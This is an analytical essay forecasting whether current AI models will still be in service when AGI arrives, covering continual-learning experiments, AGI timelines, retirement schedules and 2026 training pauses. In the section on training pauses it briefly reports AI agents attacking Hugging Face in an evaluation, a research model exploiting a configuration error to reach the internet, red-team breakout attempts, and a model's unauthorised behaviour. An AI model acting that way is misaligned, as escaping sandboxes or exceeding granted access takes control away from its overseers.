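The two gradients ($\nabla$) measure how each error responds to changes in the weights. If they point in similar directions, learning the new material also helps with the old. If they point in opposing directions, the old error rises, and the update doesn't prevent this because the new examples don't test the old abilities. An assistant trained heavily on the accountant's rule might start writing off $800 printers for every firm, or get worse at something unrelated.

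Developers can partly remedy this by mixing older data into the new training or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, but the customer has to prepare the data and start the training. Transformer also doubts that small adapters can handle large changes in skill.

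A single correction also contains very little to train on. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II, needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top league. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* compares this with a generous estimate of 23 years for a human professional, a ratio of about 2,600 to 1. The accountant gave only one correction, and it isn't clear whether it applies to all equipment, only to this client, or only until the end of the tax year.

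Most real work doesn't come with a score either. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a deployed model usually gets only text back, such as an error message, and that the company training it typically can't see the user's files and software. It proposes extracting general lessons from records of past work and then training them into the weights.

A company that now tests a model before each release would also have to test it after every update if the model kept learning. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that students learn to regard mixing training with testing as "almost a sin", and that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

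If all customers share the updated weights, one firm's confidential figures could appear in the model's answers to another firm, and malicious users could teach the model to be racist or give bad advice. Separate weights for each customer would reduce both risks but cost more. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that providers save money by processing many customers' requests together, which is less efficient when each customer has different weights.

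### What recent experiments achieved

The simplest way to update a model is to continue its original training on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues did this with six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Using a single machine with eight chips, they trained the models on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff, in sets of 6 billion and 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then tested the models on questions about news from before and after the cutoff.

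Scores on the later news rose for five of the six models, and the average gain across all six was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on the earlier news rose by 0.027, and average performance on 13 tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. The researchers attribute much of this to overlap in the data. Some 60–70% of the pages were at addresses that earlier collections had already covered, so training on the new material also repeated old material.

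The averages hide a lot of forgetting. The most improved model, OLMo2-7B, corrected 25.3% of its true-or-false answers about later news but spoiled 13.1%. Across 191 pairs of measurements, the losses roughly followed a line:

$$\text{answers spoiled} = 0.60 \times \text{answers corrected} + 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

By this formula, an update that corrects 20% of answers spoils 14.5%, and one that corrects less than about 6% does more harm than good. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to learn a little every day. But the formula probably exaggerates the problem, because small models guess at many true-or-false questions, and a correct guess can become a wrong one without the model losing any knowledge.

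This experiment is a cheap version of periodic retraining. Each model received one update, with no data from its users. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models will be more up to date than that they will learn while in use.

Teaching a model a chosen set of facts is closer to the accountant's problem. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented elections, typhoons and football tournaments for the years 2030 to 2035, so that the events could not already be in any model's training data. In their main test, they taught 542 facts about these events to three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 wrote 210 news articles about the events and about 28,000 practice questions, or 52 for each fact. Each question came with a good answer and a bad one, such as an outdated name or an unnecessary "I don't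 know".

The trained models answered 65–79% of the test questions correctly, compared with 54–63% for the original models with the new facts added to their input. Training helped most with questions about an event's consequences. The original models did better on questions about a single fact, answering about 91% correctly, mainly because the trained models were bad at recalling exact numbers. The best method overall was to train the model and also retrieve ten facts for each question. The accountant might still want a note of the $1,000 limit even if her assistant could learn, because the limit is an exact number.

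Forgetting depended on what else was in the training data. Training Llama 3.1 on the invented events alone lowered its score on a hard instruction-following test from 23% to 14%. When half of the training data was general material, the score was 25%. Zheng and colleagues also raised the number of facts to 1,536 with only a small further loss of accuracy. But they chose and checked all the facts in advance, which nobody does for a model that learns from ordinary conversations.

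*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from use directly. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software library or fixing queries to one financial database. The model attempted each new task 16 times, and the researchers scored those attempts before it could learn from the task. It could then carry experience over to later tasks by keeping records of past attempts in its input, by training an adapter, or both. The more successful form of training made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future.

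| What carried over to the next task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Changes to the weights | 37.0% |
| Records of past attempts | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Records of past attempts helped far more than changes to the weights did, which supports the view that AI can manage without weight updates. But with records alone, the model increasingly submitted answers in the database tasks without first checking them against the data. Adding weight changes restored much of this checking, so the model learned somewhat different things from the two methods.

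The longest series had only 44 tasks, perhaps a few weeks' work for a person, and in it the advantage of the records disappeared. The best use of records alone had a 32.7% success rate, and weight changes alone had 33.1%. The setup was also unusually favorable to training because software graded all 16 attempts at every task, whereas the accountant made one correction and gave no grade. The main results don't show whether the model lost abilities it had before, so they can't establish continual learning in the full sense.

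Other researchers are changing the network's design. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own weights as the model reads, mostly when it encounters something surprising. Its successor, Hope, lets different parts of the network change at different speeds. The largest versions of Titans and Hope had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, respectively. In one test, researchers added some of Hope's components to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost much of the first language while learning the second, but the modified one kept nearly all of it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this wasn't a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

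All these models are tiny compared with the leading commercial ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written early in 2026, says that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights after release. As of late November, no major developer appears to have released one that can.

Some narrower systems already learn after release. Social media feeds adjust to what users click on, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature for factories' image-recognition software. If "models" includes systems like these, the claim that models don't learn after release is false, but it is still a serious claim about general-purpose language models.

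### The argument that AGI needs continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known version of this argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. AGI has to be able to do the jobs that people do.
2. People are good at their jobs largely because they learn while doing them.
3. Deployed models don't learn this way, and better instructions can't make up for it.
4. So AGI needs models that learn lastingly from use.

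Patel came to this view after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at jobs such as choosing clips, and they did not improve. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending that student away and writing advice for the next. No written instructions would be good enough for the next student to play well on the first try.

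Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on his podcast in late 2025 that this is a major obstacle. Demis Hassabis also includes continuous learning among the problems researchers must solve before AGI. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* goes further and includes fast learning from little data in its definition of general intelligence. By that definition, a model with frozen weights might do every job in the economy and still not be AGI, so no test of its work could establish whether it qualifies.

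Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also points out that AI companies spend heavily on training models in particular skills before release. He argues that this approach would be "doomed" if a humanlike learner were close, because such a learner would soon pick up the skills itself. The spending is weak evidence about when such a learner will arrive, because a company that expects a better method in three years still needs something to sell this year, such as a model trained on spreadsheets.

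Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that in many tasks, other weaknesses hold AI back more than difficulty learning on the job. He also thinks existing training methods could work much as human learning does, although models need more examples than people and are worse at judging whether they have succeeded. He thinks both weaknesses are shrinking. If he is right, the gap described in the third premise could close gradually without a new invention.

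### The argument that long context and notes are enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel that companies only need to keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". On this view, the accountant's assistant needs a longer memory for text, better notes and a better model to use them, but its weights can stay as they are.

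*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, works out how this might go. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that it will always see and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose it can take in a million tokens at once and needs half of that for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the remaining half lasts

$$\frac{500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

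If the notes grow by only 1,000 tokens a day, a model can keep adding to them for 500 days. By then, a better model may be available to take over the notes and shorten them. The essay admits that current models aren't very good at writing such notes. A model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know. But the essay argues that developers can train this skill with existing methods.

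Notes are also easier to move to a new model, an advantage that people who want learning in the weights tend to overlook. If the accountant's assistant stores a year of lessons in its weights, she loses them when the provider withdraws the model, unless somebody trains them into its successor. If the lessons are in a text file, she can give them to the next model the same day.

However, there are limits to what a file can do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that text in a model's input mostly rearranges ideas the model already has, while changes to the weights could produce new ones. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, similarly distinguishes information from knowledge. He doubts that any system of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of someone with 20 years of experience in a profession.

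Byrnes also argues that a language model can't acquire this ability by imitating people. Developers train language models largely to predict what a person would write next. Suppose a developer similarly trains a network to predict the moves of another program while that program learns an Atari game over a million rounds. The developer then freezes the network's weights and has it continue without the program. To imitate the program properly, the network would have to reproduce, without changing its own weights, what the program does by changing its weights a million times. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do that, but Byrnes thinks no practical language model could. By the same reasoning, a model might imitate a person who has studied some mathematics for a month, but not that person's years of work building a new field.

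One commenter suggested that a model could learn as much as it can from text in its input, write training material from what it learned, update its weights on that material, and repeat. Byrnes answered that the learning would then come from the training program, not from imitation, and that his argument doesn't rule this out. Another asked why an agent that stores facts in a database and uses them later isn't already a continual learner. Byrnes said the label didn't matter to him, but this wasn't the open-ended learning he meant. A third pointed to a method that the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces an adapter for another. Byrnes thought this didn't qualify either.

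His claim about imitation is convincing but narrow. It counts against a frozen model that has to develop new fields of knowledge for decades without further training. Most jobs are closer to bookkeeping than to founding a science, and the claim hardly matters for a bookkeeping assistant that gets a new model every few months.

### Whose views changed in 2026

In mid-2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. That December, according to a summary of *What are we scaling?* (2025), he thought human-level continual learning would probably take another five to ten years. By August 2026, he was more interested in the consequences, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) argues that safety rules will have to change because they assume that training ends before deployment. Patel now seems to take the arrival of continual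 learning more for granted, but he doesn't necessarily expect it sooner.

In October 2026, Hassabis still named continuous learning as a missing piece, so his latest AGI date implies that researchers will solve it within two or three years.

In August 2025, Dario Amodei called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Early in 2026, he told Patel that longer context might achieve much of the same result. This is a somewhat different position, since it means models may not need to learn by updating their weights at all. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With five weeks of the year left, that looked unlikely for any public model, although Anthropic could have made progress in private.

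Lambert's position has held up so far, since the coding agents that shortened many people's timelines worked without updating their weights after release. This doesn't prove that models can reach AGI without doing so. Code is unusually easy to document and test, so a fresh copy of a model can find most of what it needs in the files. In some other jobs, a new employee has to learn things that aren't written down, such as which customers always pay late.

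### Before AGI, with it, or never

The no-learning reading of the persistence claim is false only if continual learning comes before AGI. Patel's view therefore counts against the claim, even though his complaint that models never improve sounds like support for it, because if he is right, AGI can't arrive until that problem is solved. Lambert's view is compatible with the claim, though he sounds like an opponent of it, because if AGI needs only scaling, models could have frozen weights until AGI arrives and afterwards.

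Daniel Kokotajlo's view falls between these. In mid-2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate coding first and then speed up the research that solves continual learning. Automated coding and continual learning might then arrive within months of each other, so their order would matter little to software buyers. He now expects automated research earlier than he did then, so he presumably also expects continual learning sooner.

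Models may also become able to learn after release gradually. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers train their models further every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that if updates keep getting more frequent, the result is effectively the same as continual learning. With daily updates and private weights, the accountant's assistant could know her rule by Friday. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* disagrees, at least about monthly updates. It accepts that regular training on successful coding sessions might produce very powerful coding agents, but doesn't count that as continual learning.

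Most forecasters define AGI by performance, so a model with frozen weights could qualify if it kept good enough notes. This gets harder as tasks get longer. A model running a year-long audit needs some way to retain what it finds in the first month, though files might be enough. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, which presumably includes learning, so a frozen model is less likely to qualify under it.

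AGI with frozen weights would still have a knowledge cutoff, though it might be much better than today's models at noticing when to search. It could also shorten the delay between a new version's cutoff and release by doing more of the training and testing itself. Each new version would then be more up to date at release, but it still wouldn't learn afterward.

Even AGI that can learn won't necessarily be up to date. A copy working at an accounting firm would learn that firm's rules but not what another copy learned at a hospital, unless the developer combined their experience and accepted the privacy risks. Some customers may not want the system to learn. A bank that has spent months checking how a system makes lending decisions has good reason to insist on a version that doesn't change, even though that version's knowledge will go out of date.

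## Whether today's models could still be in use when AGI arrives

If Anthropic follows its recent practice, it will retire Claude Fable 5.2 between November 2027 and January 2028. In that case, the same-model reading holds for Fable 5.2 only if AGI arrives within about a year.

A forecaster's median date can answer this if one also assumes how the probability spreads over the years. The simplest assumption, which is only an illustration, is that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. If the median date is $m$ years away, the chance of still being without AGI halves every $m$ years. For a model with $s$ years of service left, the chance that AGI comes before its retirement is

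$$P(\text{AGI before retirement}) = 1 - 2^{-s/m}$$

With one year of service left, this becomes $1 - 2^{-1/m}$. GPT-5.1 has about four months left on OpenAI's schedule, and Fable 5.2 has about a year. Two years would be unusually long for a current commercial model.

| Years to median date | A forecast with roughly that median | 4 months left | 1 year left | 2 years left | 1 year left, with a rising chance |
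|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shane Legg, minimal AGI | 11% | 29% | 50% | 16% |
| 6 | Metaculus, first general AI system | 4% | 11% | 21% | 2% |
| 24 | LEAP experts | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the yearly chance of AGI starts at zero and rises steadily instead of staying constant. The exponent becomes $-(s/m)^2$, and every figure for a one-year service life falls, most of all for the distant medians. People who extrapolate a trend usually think AGI is less likely next year than in the year of the median date, because AI still has to improve before it reaches the threshold. The LEAP experts' answers also fit a rising chance better than a constant one. A constant chance with a median of 2050 would put 31% of the probability before 2039, but the experts put only 25% there.

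The constant-chance figures can also be too low. A forecaster with a median of 2050 might expect AGI either before 2031, while computing power is still growing quickly, or much later. If they give the early period a 20% chance, that is about 5% a year rather than 3%.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts from November 2026 are the most favorable to the idea that a model now on sale will still be in use when AGI arrives. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, about when Fable 5.2 is likely to be retired. If they are right, a current model could easily last until AGI, but only because AGI came so quickly, which would not support the view that AI is stuck.

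### Why fast progress also replaces models sooner

These calculations treat a model's retirement date as fixed, regardless of how fast AI advances. But the progress that would bring AGI soon would also produce new models sooner, and providers need chips to run those models.

Suppose a forecaster considers two futures equally likely. In the fast one, the median date for AGI is one year away and today's models will stay in use for another six months. In the slow one, the median is six years away and the models will stay in use for another 18 months. The chance that AGI arrives while they are still in use is 29% in the fast future and 16% in the slow one, or about 23% overall. If the forecaster ignored the link between faster progress and earlier retirement and gave the models one year in both futures, the chances would be 50% and 11%, or about 30% overall, which overstates how likely today's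 models are to last until AGI.

There is stronger evidence that faster AI progress speeds up model releases than that it speeds up retirements. METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and the company has also been releasing models faster. But endoflife.date still lists at least one year of service for every Claude model from 2026. If Anthropic keeps to that, Fable 5.2 will remain in service until at least November 2027, though faster progress will bring more successors in the meantime.

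If AGI arrives very early, today's models will therefore probably still be on sale, but few people will choose them. That would meet only half of the fairer test for the same-model reading.

The first AGI would probably be a successor to today's models. Today's models have fixed weights, and people have already tried them on a great deal of work without most experts calling them AGI. Better software around a model can still improve its results, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so a model already on sale could conceivably qualify as AGI later. In that case, the outdated model would still be in use when AGI arrived because it would itself be the AGI.

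### Training pauses and shelved releases in 2026

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows down, but OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in the second half of 2026.

OpenAI's first pause followed an evaluation in July in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that some smaller-scale training had resumed by then but the largest planned run was still on hold. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September.

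The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the restart to 23 October, so people relying on earlier news could have thought for three weeks that training was still on hold.

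During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, from its line of everyday models, and now recommends it as the replacement for GPT-5 and o3. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that two more models followed on 17 November and names GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as the new Astra's predecessor. Customers who wanted a better Astra therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, a short delay compared with the 16 months or more that OpenAI's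 main models now stay available on its API.

Anthropic's pauses are harder to see from outside. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a narrower hold, on some newer models, until the software that screens for misuse improves. The narrower description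 fits the autumn as a whole better, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to post-training anyway. Anthropic's 26 October filing for its stock market listing is some evidence that the delay is real, since it already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which makes up some of the lost time.

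Fable 5.2's release doesn't rule out an effect on customers, because a pretraining delay that began in November can affect only models due in 2027. But a six-week delay would change the chance that AGI arrives before an old model is retired very little. In the table's most sensitive case, with a median of two years until AGI and one year of service left, that chance is 29%. It would fall to 26% if the delay postponed AGI but not the old model's retirement, and rise to 32% if it postponed the retirement but not AGI.

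So far, the training pauses haven't visibly kept any old model in use longer. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1's retirement on 1 October, the day it restarted training, and GPT-4o's two weeks later. Anthropic had scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement for 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay. Companies can keep retiring old models during a training pause because they already have newer ones to offer.

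### What a long pause or a plateau would change

A much longer pause would be different, because a provider would eventually run out of successors. Suppose all the leading developers stopped training and releasing frontier models for a year. Their work could not produce AGI during that year. If they also kept each model in service for an extra year, its chance of lasting until AGI would be the same as before, 11% for a model with one year left and a median forecast of six years to AGI. If they kept to their existing retirement schedules, that model would be retired before research resumed, and its chance would be close to zero. A pause raises the chance that today's models last until AGI only if it delays retirements longer than it delays AGI.

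If developers were banned from releasing new models for two years but could keep improving them in private, a model with one year left in service might last for three. With a median forecast of six years to AGI, its chance of lasting until then would rise from 11% to 29%. With a two-year median, the chance would rise to 65%. This is probably the most plausible way for the same-model reading to come true without a very early AGI.

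No such ban exists, and the leaders of the largest companies are not asking for a complete halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the first argument seems to concern a pause by American companies alone. The two disagree partly about what a pause means. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, which Amodei's essay leaves unclear. Mowshowitz also thinks the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei suggests, which would make even a pause by American companies less risky.

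Amodei wants laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety hasn't kept up. Such a law could make today's models more or less likely to last until AGI, depending on whether regulators used it to stop training, deployment or both. He had already called for slower improvement in September, but added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "Progress will still seem fast". Even at the pace he described, new models would keep replacing old ones.

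Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay AGI more than it would delay new products. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every two months, its capability researchers would then always be working with the previous model or an older one, while customers could buy the new one immediately. This would slow the feedback loop in which models help build better models, but companies would still retire old models on their usual schedule, so fewer of today's models would still be in use when AGI arrives.

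A technical plateau would also delay both a model's retirement and AGI, so it would not necessarily make today's models more likely to last until AGI, as people who expect AI to stall sometimes argue. Under the constant-chance assumption, a model's chance of lasting that long depends only on the ratio $s/m$, so doubling both the service life and the time to the median date leaves it unchanged. If a plateau extended a model's remaining service from one year to three and moved the median from six years away to 24, the chance would fall from 11% to 8%.

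Companies might keep replacing models even if new ones stopped becoming much more capable, because cheaper models also displace old ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises lower costs alongside better results, and OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If the next Astra were no better but cost a third as much, most businesses would still have a good reason to switch, and OpenAI would still have a reason to free the chips that run the old one.

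### Models the public can't use

AGI could exist in a laboratory while everybody else still uses older models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with the internal debates. Some of the models' work is public. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) says the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its mathematics library reported that they had verified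 the proof. This work is strong evidence of unusual mathematical ability, but it doesn't show that either model can do most other jobs, so it doesn't establish that AGI already exists in secret.

The best evidence on the length of this gap comes from Claude Mythos. Tech Trenches reports a post by Amodei saying that Anthropic held the model back for about four months, from February to June 2026, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5 only to approved customers, so the gap lasted longer for everyone else. OpenAI's mathematics model has been private for at least two months. It produced a result that OpenAI announced in September, and Mills still described it as unreleased on 24 November.

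The time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release also gives a rough upper limit on how long the company held it back, because a finished model can't have existed long before the end of its training data. That gap was one to two months for Claude Opus 5 and four months for GPT-6 Astra. The limit is rough because a developer might add recent data late in training to a model that was already very capable. Still, it suggests that most of the models the public eventually gets spend weeks or a few months in private, not years.

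These figures don't cover models that are never released. Some employees at both companies now doubt that the strongest internal models can ever be safe to release, and Mills reports a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. One idea is to give outsiders access through specific products for business, science or mathematics instead of releasing the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Neither company has announced a general end to releases.

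Competition also makes a long gap harder to maintain. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If one company kept its best model private, a rival could soon sell something similar. The gap could last much longer only if all the companies near the frontier kept their best models private, or if one pulled far ahead because its private model was speeding up its research. The second possibility is less remote than it was a year ago, given METR's findings at Anthropic.

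The gap also affects what a forecaster's date means, since LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and Legg's doesn't. Suppose a forecaster's median date for AGI *on public sale* is two years away, and companies hold new models back for four months. AGI will exist in a laboratory within the next year if it goes on sale within the next 16 months. The chance that a model with one year left is still in service when AGI first exists is then

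$$1 - 2^{-(12+4)/24} \approx 37\%$$

which is higher than the 29% chance that it is still in service when AGI goes on sale. With a median 24 years away, four months makes much less difference, and the chance rises only from 3% to 4%.

Someone outside the company would also have to learn that the system existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access, which would make it harder to keep AGI secret. Mowshowitz says the evaluators haven't received quite that much access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

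A company that never released its best models could still keep replacing its public ones. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but sold GPT-6.1 Sol. If the practice became permanent, the public would always be behind the laboratories, but the models available to them would change each year. It would then be fair to complain that people are using outdated AI, but today's models would still go out of use.

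### Old models after AGI

People might also keep using old models in a world with AGI because they are slow to switch to a better one that is already on sale, a possibility the word "until" obscures. This is separate from the gap between laboratory and public, which exists because a company won't sell its best model.

Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. If AGI went on sale on 1 June that year, a business that had just spent months testing Fable 5.2 for its insurance claims could keep using it for at least five months afterwards.

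Outdated AI could be common after AGI arrives even if the persistence claim is wrong. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 and a hospital keeps using a 2030 model until 2036. That model didn't exist in 2026, and most of the commercial models that did would have been gone for years.

Some old models may also stay in service because they are less capable. Anthropic screens questions to Fable 5.2 for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In most of its applications, it sends flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, two older models that would be less useful to an attacker. A company selling AGI would have even more reason to do this, so an older model might still answer questions about dangerous viruses on the day AGI goes on sale.
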